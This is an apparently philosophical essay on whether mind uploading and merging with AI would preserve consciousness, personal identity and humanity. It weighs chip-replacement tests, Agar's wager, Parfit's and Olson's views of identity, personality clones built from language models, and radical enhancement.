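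Supporters of this theory can accept Chalmers's early steps, because a chip that sits in a neuron's place keeps the physical connections. They disagree with him about a later step, in which tiny people do the neurons' jobs and gradually take over one another's work, keeping written records, until one of them does everything. An upload on shared hardware is much like this, since each processor does the work of a great many neurons in turn. On Tononi's theory, experience would fade away as the jobs were combined, while behaviour stayed the same, so supporters have to accept that a case like Joe's is possible. They also have to accept an odd conclusion about machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, by the theory's own mathematics, a large enough network of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, and Tononi agreed that such simple grids would be conscious.

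The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to metabolism and the constant risk of dying, rather than to wiring, according to *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026). A neuron has to feed itself, repair itself and get rid of waste, and these processes affect when it fires. If the part of a neuron that computes can't be cleanly separated from the part that keeps it alive, nobody could extract the computation without the living processes. Some researchers call such computation "mortal" because it can't outlast the material that performs it.

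Seth's case is hard to evaluate because every being we know to be conscious is alive and has a nervous system, and we can't yet tell which matters. Machines already take over some vital functions for patients on dialysis or a heart-lung bypass, and this doesn't seem to make them less conscious, though their brain cells are still living. An engineer could also simulate metabolism in the emulation. Sceptics would reply, as Searle did, that a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. But a simulated calculator really does add. Much of the dispute is about whether consciousness is like addition, which a simulation can actually carry out, or like rain, which it can only model, and neither side has a way to show which.

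Bekkers and Ciaunica go further than Seth and reject physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. They think that experience is fundamental, and that a living organism is what an individual subject looks like from outside. In their view, a subject has to produce and maintain itself, as a cell builds the membrane that encloses it. A chip can copy what a neuron does, but it isn't part of a living thing, so every replacement removes a little of the subject. They expect the patient to feel increasingly detached from herself, a condition called depersonalisation. Her thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign, and in the end there would be only "a speaking automaton".

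They present this as a prediction that experiments could refute. They say it would count against their theory if a person's whole brain were replaced with silicon and she behaved and reported just as before. But they also say that the chips would preserve her behaviour perfectly, and reports are behaviour. She would therefore always report that all was well, so on their own account the test could refute their theory even if it were true. If she did complain that her thoughts felt foreign, the chips would have changed what she said, and they wouldn't be perfect substitutes. Chalmers's objection to Searle also applies here, unless they allow that someone can feel alienated from her thoughts without any difference in how her brain works.

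### Asking the patient

Schneider's chip test relies on what patients notice. In her thought experiment, you stay awake while surgeons use a chip to replace a part of your brain that supports some aspect of consciousness, such as part of your visual field. If something goes missing, you will probably notice and say so. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but if they kept failing for years, we should perhaps conclude that this kind of chip can't support consciousness. If nothing goes missing, the chip can support consciousness, at least in the right setting. An AI that ran on the same chips might still lack the right organisation.

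She admits that someone could build a "sham qualia chip" that fooled the patient, and she wants such chips banned worldwide. She thinks we would know if this were happening, because fooling patients about their own vision would take a great deal of deliberate effort.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that a brain chip could mislead a patient about her own experience without being designed to deceive her. They imagine a part of the brain that checks on experience by sending queries to other regions. Surgeons replace the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a well-made chip that does the same processing. The chip answers queries with the same signal the region would have sent, so the patient concludes that she still feels thirsty, whether or not the chip produces that feeling.

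They call the general difficulty an "audience problem". Optimists about machine consciousness don't need the test, because they already expect a patient whose brain has been fully replaced to be conscious. Sceptics don't trust that patient when she says she is conscious, so they have no good reason to trust her when her brain is 90 percent silicon, or half. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't help, since people can make a mistake more easily when they reach it in small steps.

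This is a strong objection to treating a pass as evidence, but a failure could still be informative. If patients lost part of their sight although the chip matched every signal scientists could measure, the chip must lack something important. Udell and Schwitzgebel also think the test could be useful to people who care about the brain's intermediate organisation, including supporters of integrated information theory, because it might reveal that a chip produces the right outputs through the wrong internal process.

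Existing implants don't come close to testing whether a brain rebuilt in a computer would be conscious. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, and the sounds they hear are conscious experiences, so experience can depend partly on electronics. But no major theory places the experience of hearing in the inner ear, and the brain receiving the implant's signals is still alive. People with one implant and one good ear often find that the implant sounds different, but it also sends a much cruder signal, so we can't learn from the difference whether silicon itself changes experience.

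Memory prostheses reach further into the brain. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there, identified the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering, and played them back. The patients' memory improved by about 35 percent. But the device helped living tissue rather than replacing it. Even a complete artificial hippocampus would be a poor test of whether a rebuilt brain would be conscious, because Henry Molaison lost most of his hippocampus and was still conscious.

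Bekkers and Ciaunica cite artificial limbs as mild support for their prediction. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and one person described wearing a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But feeling that an object is foreign is itself an experience, and nobody thinks our experiences happen in our legs. If anything, phantom limbs are evidence against their prediction, since the feeling of the limb survives without the living limb.

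### Agar's wager

If no test can settle the question, people offered uploading will have to gamble. Agar models the choice on Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and we risk little by believing. He assumes that uploading destroys the person's brain. If Kurzweil is right that the upload would be conscious, she gets a longer life and a far more powerful mind. If Searle is right, she dies and an unfeeling machine replaces her. If she refuses, she lives either way, with whatever enhancements a living brain can take. Agar argues that even someone 80 percent sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse, because a 20 percent chance of death, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational.

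Agar puts no values on the outcomes, but his conclusion depends on them. We can measure each outcome in years of good human life and count death as zero. Uploading then has the higher expected value if:

chance of success > value of refusing ÷ value of a successful upload

Success means that the upload is conscious and is the same person who was uploaded. Whether it is the same person is a separate question from whether it is conscious, and requiring both can only lower the chance of success. The values in this table are invented, and the last column uses Agar's 80 percent.

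| | Refuse | Successful upload | Chance needed | Expected value of uploading at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying, six months left | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 40 |
| Healthy, values a long digital life in full | 40 | 400 | 10% | 320 |
| Healthy, sees little extra in a digital life | 40 | 48 | 83% | 38.4 |
| Healthy, medicine offers 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 880 |

Uploading is an excellent bet for the dying patient, even if she thinks it has only a 5 percent chance of working. Agar concedes that it could be rational for people with a terminal illness. The second row is a problem for him, because a healthy person who really values a successful upload at ten times her current life would still accept a 20 percent risk of death.

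He answers that people don't, or shouldn't, value it so highly. Most of us would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, a modestly enhanced person could live longer, stay healthy and learn languages with ease, and would have few desires that only a vast intelligence could satisfy. A vast intelligence might even stop caring about her children. The third row follows from this argument, and the fourth from his hope that medicine will lengthen lives enormously before anyone can upload. For that he relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, whose predictions many scientists reject.

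The philosopher Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that nobody could follow a rule against doing anything that might kill them, since even crossing a road or having a routine operation might. He also thinks the chance that uploading means death is lower than Agar allows. If it were 1 percent, uploading would be the better choice in every row, though only narrowly in the last. Agar's argument survives the first objection if we treat it as a comparison of odds and values rather than a rule, but then it no longer shows that uploading is irrational for everyone who has doubts.

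Waiting is often better than either choice. The healthy person in the second row could live her 40 years and upload when she is dying. Her expected value would be 40 + 0.8 × 400 = 360, versus 320 if she uploaded now. Even with a 10 percent chance of an accident destroying her brain first, waiting would be worth about 328. She would also have 40 more years of evidence about whether uploading works.

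This weakens the case for merger as a way to keep up with AI, which would need healthy people to join early and in large numbers. Altman's claim that humans must merge or fade away would change the calculation if refusing meant dying soon, because everyone would then be in the first row. But uploading would then be a last resort.

The gamble is also worse for humanity than for one person. If Searle is right, other people can still enjoy their lives after one person uploads. But if everyone uploads, nobody is left to enjoy theirs, and nothing the uploads said would reveal the mistake.

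## Would the uploaded person be the same person?

Suppose the sceptics about silicon consciousness are wrong and a woman's upload is conscious. The upload remembers the woman's wedding, worries about her children and says that the procedure worked. The woman who went in for the scan could still be dead, and the upload could be a new person who came into existence when the technicians started the computer and who wrongly believes that she has been alive for fifty years.

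Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a long 2010 paper, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kind of experiences. Chalmers would survive the twin's death, but if somebody killed Chalmers, he would die, and the twin's survival would be at best some consolation. The twins are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same). The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Painting one of them red changes how it looks, but it is still the same ball. Someone who uploads may not mind some changes, but she wants to be the same person afterward.

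### What has to continue

Most people who expect to survive uploading rely on psychological continuity. On this theory, a later person is you if her mind grew out of yours in the right way, much as your mind today grew out of your mind yesterday. The theory doesn't require neurons, so a mind running on a computer could be yours if the scan causally connects it to your present mind.

The philosopher Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that uploading could not move a person into a computer, because we are material things, and apparently animals. An animal can replace nearly all its matter over the years, but it can't replace all of it at once, and nobody can move it by sending information. Telegraphing a complete description of a dog would not move the dog. A scan likewise leaves the human animal where it was, whether unharmed, injured or dead. Each of us was also once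 an embryo, which no computer ever was.

In 1970, Bernard Williams supported the view that personal identity depends on the body with a thought experiment. A man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first erase your memories and give you somebody else's. Most people would be just as terrified as if they were going to keep their memories. If psychological continuity made you the same person, losing your memories should come as a relief, because you wouldn't be there when the pain began.

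Many philosophers take a position between these, that a person lasts as long as her brain exists and supports her mental life. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber describes this as arguably the standard view. If surgeons destroyed the rest of your body and kept your brain working normally, your thoughts would go on, and it is hard to deny that you would survive. Weber accepts that the brain could become artificial, as long as it remains the same object throughout.

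Robert Nozick proposed that you are whichever later being continues you most closely, provided it is close enough. Kurzweil, in a passage Olson quotes, calls himself "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time" and compares this to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley have each argued that a person can branch, so that two later people with equal claims both continue one earlier person.

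The table applies these views to four cases. In the last case, a computer rebuilds the person from letters, recordings and other people's memories, without a brain scan.

| | Copy, original destroyed | Copy, original alive | Gradual replacement | Rebuilding from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | You survive | Neither is you | You survive | You return only if the records hold enough of your mind |
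| Animal (Olson) | You die | You are the original | You stay in your body, perhaps with an artificial brain | You stay dead |
| Same brain (Weber) | You die | You are the original | You survive if it is slow enough | You stay dead |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | You survive | You are the original | You survive | You may return, if the copy is close enough |
| Pattern (Kurzweil) | You survive | Both are you | You survive | You return if the pattern matches |
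| Branching (Cerullo, Wiley) | You survive | Both continue you | You survive | You return only if the records hold enough of your mind |

### When the original walks away

Copying a brain without harming it is the hardest case for believers in uploading. Parfit imagines that he has often travelled to Mars by a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that the new scanner leaves his body intact, so he can soon talk to himself on Mars. But it has also damaged his heart, and he will die within days. His replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. The man on Earth is a little consoled, but he will still soon lose consciousness forever.

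Chalmers turns a similar thought into an argument for pessimists. In his example, technicians upload Dave and leave his body intact, so there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave.

1. If the original is still alive, DigiDave isn't Dave.
2. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the original is alive, he isn't Dave when the technicians destroy the original.
3. So DigiDave isn't Dave when the technicians destroy the original.

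Premise 1 is plausible because BioDave would seem to keep Dave's house and friends. Premise 2 is plausible because what happens to the body on the table seems irrelevant to who is in the computer.

Nozick's theory conflicts with premise 2, since DigiDave becomes Dave's closest continuer once BioDave no longer exists. But then whether Dave wakes up in the computer depends on whether a technician destroys his body. Psychological theorists have a similar problem. One person can't be two people, so they usually say that you survive only if you don't branch. Olson points out that a physically harmless scan would then be fatal, because neither the person on the table nor the one in the computer would be you. If Martians were secretly scanning your brain, you could cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

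Anyone who thinks a person is a pattern can say that both Daves are Dave, just as two printed copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same novel. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object like a novel, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies.

Susan Schneider calls the pattern view patternism and criticises it partly because of these duplicates. She also objects that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular time and place and makes things happen there. Olson argues similarly that a person can't be a pattern, because people change, for instance when they fall asleep, and patterns don't. If someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs change, but the square pattern doesn't become round. A person could be a thing that has a pattern, but then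 copying the pattern into another thing doesn't move the person. This seems to me a decisive objection to the view that a person is literally a pattern, though it doesn't affect the other theories.

The branching view does better because it doesn't require the two Daves to be one person. An article from Carboncopies defends it against the common assumption that Dave's stream of consciousness stays in his brain while a new one starts in the machine. On this view, Dave's life divides into two branches, and neither is more his than the other. He loses nothing if his body is destroyed at the moment of the scan, but destroying it an hour later would kill someone, because by then BioDave would have a life of his own.

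Olson tests such views by imagining kidnappers who will scan his brain without harming it and then let him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the person in the computer. If both would continue him equally, a selfish man should be indifferent, but Olson would far rather they tortured the computer person. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) imagines a legal case in which he has committed a crime and the police catch his replica. The replica protests that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before the replica existed, and most of us would agree.

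These reactions suggest that few people believe in branching when it matters, but they are weak evidence that it is false, because nobody has ever met a copy of themselves. Olson admits that his own reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

### A day, ten years or an instant

Gradual replacement seems to avoid these problems, since there is usually only one candidate at the end. Chalmers's argument for optimists replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way:

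1. Dave after each operation is the same person as Dave before it.
2. If that is true of every operation, Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave at the start.
3. So the fully artificial Dave is the Dave we started with.

Premise 2 follows from the logic of identity: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. To deny premise 1, a pessimist would have to say that replacing 1 percent of a brain can end a person's life. If the surgeons made the steps smaller, the pessimist would eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron can do so. In that case, the ordinary death of brain cells might already have killed us all without our noticing. A pessimist could reply that Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too.

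Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake throughout, no single swap interrupts his stream of consciousness. One stream therefore runs from beginning to end, which makes it hard to see where a new person could have come in.

But even a fast replacement would be gradual in a sense, as Wiley and Koene (2015) point out in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. At a million neurons a second, replacing all 86 billion would take 86,000 seconds, just under a day. Doing it over ten years would mean replacing about 270 neurons a second. The finished brain would be the same either way, down to the last connection. If replacement over ten years preserves the person, it is hard to say why replacement over a day, an hour or a minute wouldn't. The series ends in an instant swap, in which billions of tiny devices first learn what their neurons do and then all take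 over at the same moment.

Wiley and Koene then connect the instant swap to scan-and-copy. In their version, engineers build the same artificial brain somewhere else, so the only difference is distance. They quote a 2012 objection by Schneider and Joseph Corabi that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that replacement in the skull also involves jumps, because each device sits 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) from the neuron it replaces. Over 86 billion neurons, these jumps total 860 to 8,600 kilometres.

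The total is less impressive than it sounds because it adds together many small distances. If a thousand people each take one step to the left, nobody has walked a kilometre. Their better point is that no particular distance or speed looks like a sensible limit. They conclude that we should either accept both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy or reject both.

Weber thinks the speed of replacement does matter, and that we already believe this about ordinary things. A car is still your car if a garage replaces its worn parts over the years, but not if the mechanics throw away every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones. He thinks speed matters only because it affects whether the object keeps itself going, with its state at one moment causing its state at the next. A new chip in a working brain is at first supported by the established parts, and later becomes one of the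 established parts that support the next new chip. In an instant swap, no established parts remain to support the new ones.

He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, three are newcomers at any moment, and the other 97 percent carry the object forward. At ten parts per unit, the established share falls to 70 percent. The same reasoning gives a formula for a brain:

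share of the brain still new = time a part takes to settle in ÷ time the whole replacement takes

The table assumes that settling in takes an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Whole replacement takes | Neurons per second | Share still new |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | About 270 | 0.001% |
| 100 days | About 10,000 | 0.04% |
| One day | 1 million | 4% |
| Two hours | 12 million | 50% |
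| An instant | All at once | 100% |

On these figures, replacing the brain over a day is nearly as good as taking ten years, but two hours looks risky. Nobody knows how long a new part takes to settle in, though, or exactly what settling in means. A perfect chip does all its neuron's work from the first signal, so a hundredth of a second might be enough. In that case, if the whole replacement took one second, only 1 percent of the brain would still be settling in at any moment, and only a simultaneous swap would be fatal.

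Weber accepts that the boundary between survival and death would be blurred, as it is for cars and trees. This is much harder to accept about oneself. According to Pomona College's *Parfit’s Teletransporter Notes for November 20*, Williams thought it impossible to conceive of there being no definite answer to whether you will have a future person's experiences. If the surgeons choose a borderline speed and the patient wakes up in pain, it seems either you feel that pain or you don't.

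Chalmers leans towards optimism but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He thinks optimists should answer the case of the two Daves by saying that Dave branches, and that pessimists should answer the speeding-up argument by saying that the intermediate stages carry a person across. He would hesitate before any procedure that destroyed his brain all at once. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and certain that it is the safest method. Preferring the gradual method is sensible even for someone who can't choose between the theories. As the first table shows, on every view where you survive scan-and-copy, you also survive gradual replacement, and on the same-brain view you survive only gradual replacement.

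He also expects most people to become convinced once their friends have gone through it and seem unchanged. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, go further and treat continued identity after uploading as something society constructs. A society could decide that an upload is still married and owns her house, but that wouldn't show that she had survived. In Parfit's story, his wife has often used the teletransporter and grins at his nerves over breakfast, but her grin isn't evidence that she survived, because a replacement would have grinned too.

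The advantage of gradual replacement may also end once the patient's last neuron has been replaced. Much of the appeal of uploading is that people with artificial brains could travel as data, keep backups and move to better hardware when the old kind wears out. Each of these involves making a copy. If only gradual replacement preserves a person, the patient would die when she sent herself to a faster computer, however carefully surgeons had replaced her neurons. To survive while keeping up with AI systems that move to new chips every year or two, she would have to replace her own chips a few at a time during every upgrade.

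### Rebuilding someone from letters

Kurzweil hopes that AI will rebuild his father from records, and Chalmers takes the idea seriously. Chalmers argues that human brains have a lot in common, so a superintelligent AI with extensive video and detailed brain images might get close to a working equivalent of the person. An optimist could compare a reconstructed Einstein to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would call him a copy.

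Today's attempts are much cruder. Developers give a language model a person's messages, or the transcript of a long interview, and ask it to answer as that person would. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a preprint on these "personality clones", separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the clone resembles one particular person, whether it passes for a human, and whether it is an individual with anything of its own at stake. A chatbot playing a fictional character can pass for human, so passing for human is no evidence that a dead person is back.

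There is some evidence that clones can resemble particular people. Clones based on interviews match a person's survey answers less often than people repeat their own, but at a substantial fraction of that rate. Suppose a woman retakes a survey two weeks later and gives the same answers to 80 percent of the questions, while her clone matches 60 percent. The clone is then three-quarters as consistent with her as she is with herself, at least on the kinds of questions found in surveys.

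Brunet measures resemblance by how well a judge can tell the clone's conversations from the person's:

resemblance = 1 − |2 × judge's accuracy − 1|

A stranger who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a resemblance of 1, the maximum. A colleague who is right 75 percent of the time gives 0.5, and a husband who is right 95 percent of the time gives 0.1. So the same clone can be a perfect match for a stranger and almost no match for the husband. Brunet accepts this, because the score describes a system, an observer and a test together, and he makes no claim about what identity ultimately is. The score is a reasonable way to test a product, but whether the woman has survived can't depend on who reads the transcripts.

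Brunet suspects that a person's style and values are easy to clone, and that the hard parts are how she changes through experience and events whose consequences she can't undo. An operator can restart a clone after a quarrel, so the clone may never have to live with what it said. Brunet says the best possible clone would diverge from the original "as the original would have diverged from itself".

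Missing information is a more basic problem. Suppose a woman regretted her marriage for thirty years and never told anyone. A clone built from her anniversary cards would believe she had been happily married. An AI might guess the secret, but it couldn't be sure, because many different women could have written the same cards. Even on theories that allow a person to come back as a computer program, an AI that fills large gaps with plausible inventions is making someone new who shares part of her past.

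A complete record of someone's brain would leave a different problem. Olson imagines two societies that each have a detailed scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society has many questions for him but wants to spare the man himself, so it plans to question a replica. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back, to attract visitors. Both would have to run the same data on the same kind of computer. If the psychological theory is right, nothing they could do would make one result Wittgenstein and the other a replica. Olson finds this absurd because he thinks an original is obviously different from a copy.

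### If identity isn't what matters

Parfit would say that once we know what both societies did, there is nothing more to learn. He imagines operations that replace anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The patient is clearly still there after the 1 percent operation, but most people would say he isn't after the 100 percent operation. When about half the cells are replaced, we naturally ask whether the person who wakes up is the patient or only someone like him.

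Parfit calls this an empty question. He compares it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting and started again years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club. Once we know who came to the meetings and what they did, there is no further fact about whether it is the same club. He thinks the same is true of people, though he admits this is very hard to believe about oneself.

Parfit's best-known argument concerns a person who divides. Suppose each half of your brain could support your whole mental life, and surgeons move each half into a new body. If only one transplant had worked, you would have survived. When both work, you can't be both people, since they are two and you are one. But your relation to each is the same as if the other transplant had failed, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. He concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival.

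Parfit thinks that what matters is Relation R, which Steuwer (2020) summarises in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last summer or carrying out a plan you made then. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. On this view, being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

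This would greatly help the case for merger, whose third premise is that each step preserves the person and what matters about her life. If Parfit is right, supporters need only show that the upload inherits enough of her psychology, regardless of whether it is numerically the same person, how fast the surgeons worked or how many copies there are.

The division argument doesn't fully support that conclusion, though. Parfit (1993) acknowledges that someone could accept the argument and still insist that the relation have its normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain. Division can meet that condition because each body receives half of the person's brain, but an upload made by scanning and destroying the brain can't. Parfit thinks any cause will do, but he needs other arguments for that.

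Parfit's view also weakens the case for merger. If being replicated is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival never included the special bond we expect to have with our future selves. Parfit says that when he convinces himself of this, he cares less about his own future and death seems less bad. Someone who felt the same would have less reason to upload to escape death.

The more serious difficulty is that Relation R comes in degrees. Suppose a woman of thirty has 1,000 direct links to herself the next day. At eighty, she might have 200 links to her thirty-year-old self, while a clone built from everything she had written by thirty might have 150. These numbers are invented, but the comparison isn't far-fetched, since people forget most of their lives and old emails don't change. If direct links are what matter, the clone could preserve her almost as well as growing old does,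 even though nobody would call it an upload.

The same relation could also hold, to a much lesser degree, between her and minds that nobody modelled on her. She shares opinions, jokes and ambitions with her children and her students, some of which they got from her. A language model that learned from the writing of millions of people has a trace of each of them. The AI company researcher who could accept the end of humanity because the AIs had learned from human text was relying on something like this. A supporter of merger who says that identity doesn't matter, and that enough psychological inheritance will do, has to explain why a small amount of inheritance wouldn't have some value too.

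Supporters could answer that Parfit has a threshold. He counts two days in a life as strongly connected only if they share at least half the usual number of direct links, and only an unbroken chain of strong links makes a person continuous. The woman of eighty has such a chain back to thirty and a good upload would have one too, while the clone doesn't. This is a large difference. But Parfit thought direct links mattered as well as chains, and he chose the figure of half, so the difference between uploads and other AI systems becomes one of degree.

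The relation may also be too broad. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that it holds between branches as well as along each one. DigiDave would then survive in BioDave, who has never been inside the computer, and few people would call that survival.

### Whether humanity survives

Even if the most generous theories are right and everyone who uploads survives, humanity could still end. If one million people out of eight billion uploaded themselves and the rest died out, one person in 8,000 would survive. The survivors would have good reason to be pleased, and they might carry on much of human culture, but most families, and probably most languages, would have ended.

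Copying widens the gap. Suppose an engineer uploads and makes a billion copies of herself, which then run the world. On the pattern view the copies would all be one person, and on the branching view they would be a billion people with the same childhood. Either way, every mind in charge would once have been human, but nearly everything that people know, love and disagree about would be gone, except what she remembered.

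Humanity can also continue without the same people surviving, as it always has. Everybody born before 1900 has died, but humanity is still here because they had children and taught them things. This didn't depend on any theory of personal identity. Whether a species or a civilisation continues depends on how many people take part, how varied they are and what they pass on, and one person's survival, even if perfect, doesn't settle any of these.

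Supporters might hope that AI will later bring back those who were left out, by rebuilding them from records. Chalmers doubts that our successors would want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived, or even everyone who left records. He plans to write about uploading so that they may rebuild him "if only to prove me wrong". Most people will leave much less for an AI to work from and will give it no particular reason to rebuild them.

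## Is radical enhancement itself a way of replacing humanity?

Suppose merging with AI goes as well as its supporters could hope. Everyone can take part, everyone who takes part survives, and no AI system displaces anyone. A thousand years later, our descendants live for centuries, have thoughts we couldn't follow and care little for most of what we love. They can trace their families back to us, but a visitor from our time might still say that humanity was gone.

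Nicholas Agar, who argues against uploading, would probably agree with the visitor. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes him as endorsing moderate enhancement, which takes abilities to levels within or close to what humans can reach now, and rejecting radical enhancement. Agar's benchmarks in *Humanity's End* (2010) are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Blackford suggests that a drug that helped someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a borderline case, but that running like a cheetah could not be called moderate.

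### One upgrade at a time

Supporters of merger can answer that humanity doesn't end at any point along the way:

1. People today are human.
2. If someone is human, one small upgrade doesn't stop her being human.
3. So people will still be human after any number of small upgrades.

The essay *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* starts from similar steps and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone with an artificial joint or heart is plainly human, and someone with an artificial memory probably is. If she also has constant AI assistance, regulated emotions, synthetic organs and a life of several centuries, it is less obvious that she is still human. The essay concludes that no single modification ends humanity, but that the "accumulated transformation may."

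Philosophers call arguments of this kind sorites arguments, after the Greek word for a heap. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, so it seems that you could keep taking grains until only one was left and still have a heap. Each step looks harmless, but small differences add up. Suppose each generation can remember 10 percent more than its parents could, which is less than the difference between many pairs of sisters. After 50 generations, people could remember about 117 times as much as we can.

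Human evolution is a real case of gradual change producing a different species. We descend from a small insect-eating mammal that lived in the time of the dinosaurs. Every animal in the line from that mammal to us belonged to the same species as its parents, but we don't belong to the same species as that mammal.

So the argument can't show that our enhanced descendants would be human. Supporters gain nothing by asking critics which step replaced us, since nobody could say which grain's removal ended the heap either. But the argument does partly defend each upgrade taken alone, because a critic can't reasonably say that an artificial heart, or any other single change, would end humanity.

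Small steps also preserve some relations between the first generation and the last, such as descent, but not resemblance. If every generation kept 95 percent of what its parents cared about and never recovered the rest, only about 8 percent would be left after 50 generations. Chalmers's argument about replacing Dave's brain piece by piece is stronger because it concerns identity, which does carry over from one step to the next.

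Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, argues more carefully for small steps, without relying on what counts as human. A society would enhance itself moderately, wait for the new abilities to become normal, and repeat this until its members had abilities that we would call radical. Brennan argues that Agar's objections apply only to people who change so suddenly that they lose touch with their own past. But a child born late in the process would need all the earlier upgrades and the newest one, which might be a radical change for her. Brennan therefore proposes measuring each person's starting point at the age of two or later, and giving some upgrades before birth or in infancy so that any later ones are moderate.

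This would protect each person, because nobody would lose a life she had already begun to value, but it wouldn't protect what people hope will outlast them. For example, a poet who wants readers in a thousand years wouldn't be much consoled to learn that people will lose interest in her poems gradually.

Going slowly gives people time to change their minds. Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with "successive stocktakes" and points at which to decide what to do next. But the people who take stock at step 30 will judge by standards that the previous 29 steps helped to form. They may also be unable to stop if their competitors carry on. Nick Bostrom, a well-known supporter of enhancement, warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that undirected evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent forms while gradually eliminating every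 kind of being that we care about. He argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

### Values that belong to a species

Agar's case against radical enhancement rests partly on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value ways of living that have no value for members of another. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) of *Humanity's End* illustrates this with chimpanzees. We are closely related to them, but few of us take great joy in picking lice out of one another's hair or using sticks to eat ants out of logs. Bostrom expects posthumans still to enjoy chess and quantum physics. Agar asks what basis Bostrom has for this, and Bronstein thinks he is right to ask.

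Something similar could happen within one life. A woman who loves singing in her village choir might have an enhancement that greatly sharpens her hearing and musical understanding. She now notices every late entry and flat note, and the music seems childishly simple. She gives up the choir, and with it most of her friends. In Agar's later book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), as Brennan summarises it, a radically enhanced person finds the achievements and experiences of her earlier life boring and irrelevant, which effectively kills her past self.

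Agar thinks she would have reason to refuse even if the change brought her something better. Davies (2016) explains in *Enhancement and the conservative bias* that Agar wants us to avoid changes that alienate us from our present sources of value, even if the new sources would be objectively better. People often feel this way about what they love, as when a father wouldn't swap his daughter for a more talented child.

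Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support species relativism. People disagree about a great deal, and it may be natural for them to chafe at human limits, so their shared values needn't include remaining human. A reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that computers have raised our intellectual abilities far beyond what was possible in the eighteenth century, and asks whether a critic who had foreseen them then could justifiably have condemned them. As the example shows, great new abilities needn't ruin old pleasures. But computers left our hearing, affections and sense of humour more or less unchanged, while radical enhancement could alter these directly.

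Agar's argument is also weaker for people who are born enhanced. The woman's great-granddaughter never liked simple music, so she doesn't lose a choir as the woman did. The loss then falls on people like us, who want certain things to continue, and we have to weigh it against whatever our descendants gain.

### Human nature and consent

Other critics think enhancement threatens more than what people enjoy. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama believes that all humans share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", and that every human has a higher moral status than the rest of the natural world. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he warns that denying this would lead us down "a very perilous path". Bostrom interprets Fukuyama as fearing that new kinds of people would destroy the principle of equal dignity for all, on which liberal democracy depends.

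*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else, so they could extend it to posthumans too. Bostrom adds that hunter-gatherers might already think of us as posthuman, since we read, live in cities and have lifespans about three times as long as theirs, yet we have not lost our dignity. He says that dignity depends on what we are and could become, not on our "pedigree".

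This is a good answer to the claim that posthumans must be worthless, but it doesn't show that they would be a continuation of us. If pedigree doesn't matter, a machine with the right qualities could have the same dignity. Bostrom accepts this and wants moral recognition for everyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

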